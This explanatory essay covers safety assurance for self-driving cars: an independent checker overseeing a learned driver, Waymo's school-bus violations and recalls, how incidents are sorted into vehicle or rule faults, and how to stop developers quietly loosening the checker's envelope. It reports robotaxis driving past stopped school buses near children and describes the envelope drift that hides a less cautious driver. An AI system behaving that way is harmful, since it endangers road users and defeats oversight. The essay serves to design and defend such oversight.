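Errors in a retrained perception network are most dangerous when the doer and the checker both use it. Suppose the new camera network misses one pedestrian in 20,000, and the checker's separate lidar misses one in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 20 million encounters. If the checker uses the camera network instead, the doer and the checker miss the same person once in 20,000. The proofs are still correct, but they depend on accurate positions, so they can't establish that the vehicle is safe until testers have measured the new network's errors. Higher average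 accuracy isn't enough, because any new errors would affect the doer and the checker at once.

In a new city, the car-following formula stays the same, but its parameter values may have to change, for example if the city has steep hills. Developers also have to find out whether the checker's sensors work in local conditions, such as snow or tram traffic.

A written definition helps most when the law changes. If a state lowers the speed limit outside schools, engineers can change one number in the definition on the day the law takes effect. A driving model trained on recordings has learned from people who obeyed the old limit, and no recordings exist yet of people obeying the new one. Other legal changes take more work. If drivers had to stop for a new type of emergency vehicle, the checker would need a way to recognise it.

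### Waymo and stopped school buses

A learned driver can struggle to follow even a clear rule that hasn't changed. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Lawmakers wrote this rule without reference to any training data, and it has no distances or braking rates to calibrate.

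On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. The robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, which *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

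By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, which it listed in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place. In one of them, a robotaxi drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

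Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed the vehicles to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a robotaxi was yielding to a school bus, its software sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the robotaxi drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. This account comes from the company, not an investigator, and Waymo does not say in the report whether the change involved retraining a model.

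If the account is right, the vehicle wrongly put not obstructing others above staying still for the bus. Rulebooks are meant to settle this kind of conflict. Waymo's update stopped the vehicle from ranking the two aims this way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five later violations in Austin may have involved vehicles that didn't have it yet.

But violations continued after every vehicle had the update. School Transportation News reported that the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January, five more than about eight weeks earlier (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). That was a slower rate than before, but those weeks included the winter holidays.

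The NTSB has published a preliminary account of one of these incidents, which occurred on 12 January 2026. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause by September 2026. The vehicle's software and the agent's answer both played a part in the sequence, but that doesn't establish why either went wrong or whether the other incidents happened in the same way.

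Five vehicles with human drivers also passed that bus. Waymo told CBS News that it was confident its vehicles were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. It may be right, but human drivers also encounter far more school buses, so a fair comparison would need violations per encounter for both in the same city. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, that wouldn't show that its vehicles obey the rule, which applies to every driver at every stopped bus.

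On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the software update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet found that the remedy failed. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny blog, 2026).

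Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If violations in Austin had continued at 1.5 a week, the chance of two school weeks without one would be only 5%. The lack of citations would therefore be strong evidence of improvement if every violation led to a citation. Showing that the rate was below one a year would take about three school years without a violation.

The wording of the school-bus rule does not depend on the training data, but a vehicle still has to recognise a school bus and its signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". A checker could avoid interpreting the lights by treating every stationary school bus as if its signals were on. It would still have to recognise the bus, and the vehicle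 could wait behind one parked for the night.

Waymo described an onboard validation layer for its learned driver in the same month as the recall. Its recall report does not mention the layer, so it is unclear whether the layer had a rule about school buses.

### What an incident reveals about the definition

After an incident, developers need to know whether to repair the vehicle or the definition. They can replay the event against the envelope that was in force at the time:

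- If the vehicle left the envelope, it broke a rule. Developers should repair the vehicle and leave the rule alone. They also need to find out why the checker allowed the action, because retraining the doer would leave that fault in place.
- If the vehicle stayed inside the envelope, but a stricter value in an existing rule would have prevented the harm, a number may be wrong. Developers should look for new evidence about that number and repeat every test that depends on it.
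- If no value in any existing rule would have helped, a rule is missing. Developers have to write one, or narrow the ODD until they have.

The replay should use positions from an independent source where possible, such as a street camera. If the vehicle failed to detect a wheelchair user, its log will not include that person, and the checker will find no broken rule. Developers who relied on that log might write a new rule even though the existing one was adequate and the checker's information was wrong.

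In the school-bus incidents, Waymo's vehicles broke an existing traffic law, whatever rules their software contained. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (Waymo, 2026) describes a recall that is harder to classify, in which vehicles could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. There may have been no rule that required them to stop, or the threshold for stopping may have been too high. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also reports that, after it emerged that Waymo's vehicles could enter closed freeway construction zones at speed, the company restricted freeway driving until it could update the software to detect and avoid those zones. Narrowing the ODD is a sensible first repair because it can take effect before anyone knows exactly what is wrong.

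In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the robotaxi braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. That comparison seems to use the same starting speed for both drivers, so it doesn't show whether 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) was too fast. With the 1.5 metres of clearance and the braking from the earlier parked-bus example, 27 km/h is slow enough only if a hidden child walks out at no more than about 1.3 m/s, though the actual clearance may have been different. NHTSA is investigating how the vehicles are intended to behave near schools, including their speed.

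One incident doesn't prove that a value in the definition is wrong. Suppose a robotaxi keeps the 79.1-metre gap from the car-following example and hits a car that brakes at 9 m/s², when the envelope is based on a maximum of 8. Raising that maximum to 9 would lengthen the gap to 85.4 metres behind every car. The people who chose 8 may have known that some cars brake harder and accepted the risk. Developers should change the value if such braking is more common than they assumed, or if they no longer consider the risk acceptable.

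### Who may change the envelope

The definition can also change gradually if the team that trains the doer can edit it. For example, each new doer might follow a little more closely than the last, so that the checker keeps making it brake. Raising the follower's assumed braking by 5% is quicker than retraining the doer. If the team does this for five releases, the value rises from 4 to 5.1 m/s², and the following distance at 30 m/s falls from 79.1 to 53.1 metres. No single change shortens the distance by more than 6 metres, so each may look minor. But if the vehicle can really brake at only 4 m/s², it could now hit the car in front at 52 km/h.

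The checker would also intervene less after each change, which could look like an improvement in the doer. Developers can detect this by testing every new doer against the original envelope as well as the current one. If a new doer violates the original envelope more often than its predecessors did, it has become less cautious, and the changes to the envelope have masked this.

To prevent such drift, a separate team should own the envelope, and its managers shouldn't be responsible for journey times or release dates. The doer's developers can propose changes, since they often know best where the checker brakes needlessly, but they shouldn't approve them. Every change should create a new version with an entry like this invented one:

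| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Follower's assumed braking raised from 4.0 to 4.2 m/s² |
| Effect | Following distance at 30 m/s falls from 79.1 to 73.4 m |
| Reason | New tyres on every vehicle |
| Evidence | Wet-track tests by an outside laboratory, including worn tyres |
| Proposed by | Planning team |
| Approved by | Envelope team and an outside assessor |
| Tests to repeat | Car-following, emergency stops and fallback |

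If the reason for changing the definition were "fewer interventions with the new planner", an outside assessor could immediately see that the team was fitting the definition to the planner. The assessor needs to come from outside because the team that defines safe operation and the team that trains the planner both work for a company that benefits from a faster vehicle.

Version control also has to cover material that changes what a rule means without changing its text. If annotators receive new instructions about which vehicles count as school buses, a rule about school buses will apply to different vehicles. Changes to maps or to the questions that a vehicle sends to remote agents can have the same effect.

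These controls take time, which is a problem when a rule is dangerously weak. Companies could let the envelope's owners tighten a rule immediately and have the change reviewed afterwards, but require approval before anyone loosens one. Tightening a rule can also cause harm, for example by making robotaxis stop in front of fire engines, so the later review is still necessary.

Waymo's recall report shows part of how one company divides these decisions. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release the school-bus update outside the normal schedule. Its Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct the recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo does not explain in the report who may change the rules its vehicles follow.

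### Monitoring vehicles in service

Developers can sort and fix only the incidents they hear about. The UN regulations require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after approval, in order to promote safety throughout the vehicles' lives, according to GlobalAutoRegs. To help maintain the definition, each incident report should identify the versions of the doer, perception software and envelope in use. Otherwise, investigators can't tell whether a problem began with a retrained model or a changed rule.

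Monitoring also needs data from sources other than the vehicle. A robotaxi that fails to recognise a school bus's stop arm may record passing the bus as an ordinary manoeuvre. Waymo's own field monitoring found what it calls the first known event, but many of the reports from Austin came from cameras mounted on the buses, which don't depend on what the robotaxi recognised. For most rules, no such camera exists to record violations. To find out how closely robotaxis pass wheelchair users, a regulator might have to install roadside cameras or ask the wheelchair users.
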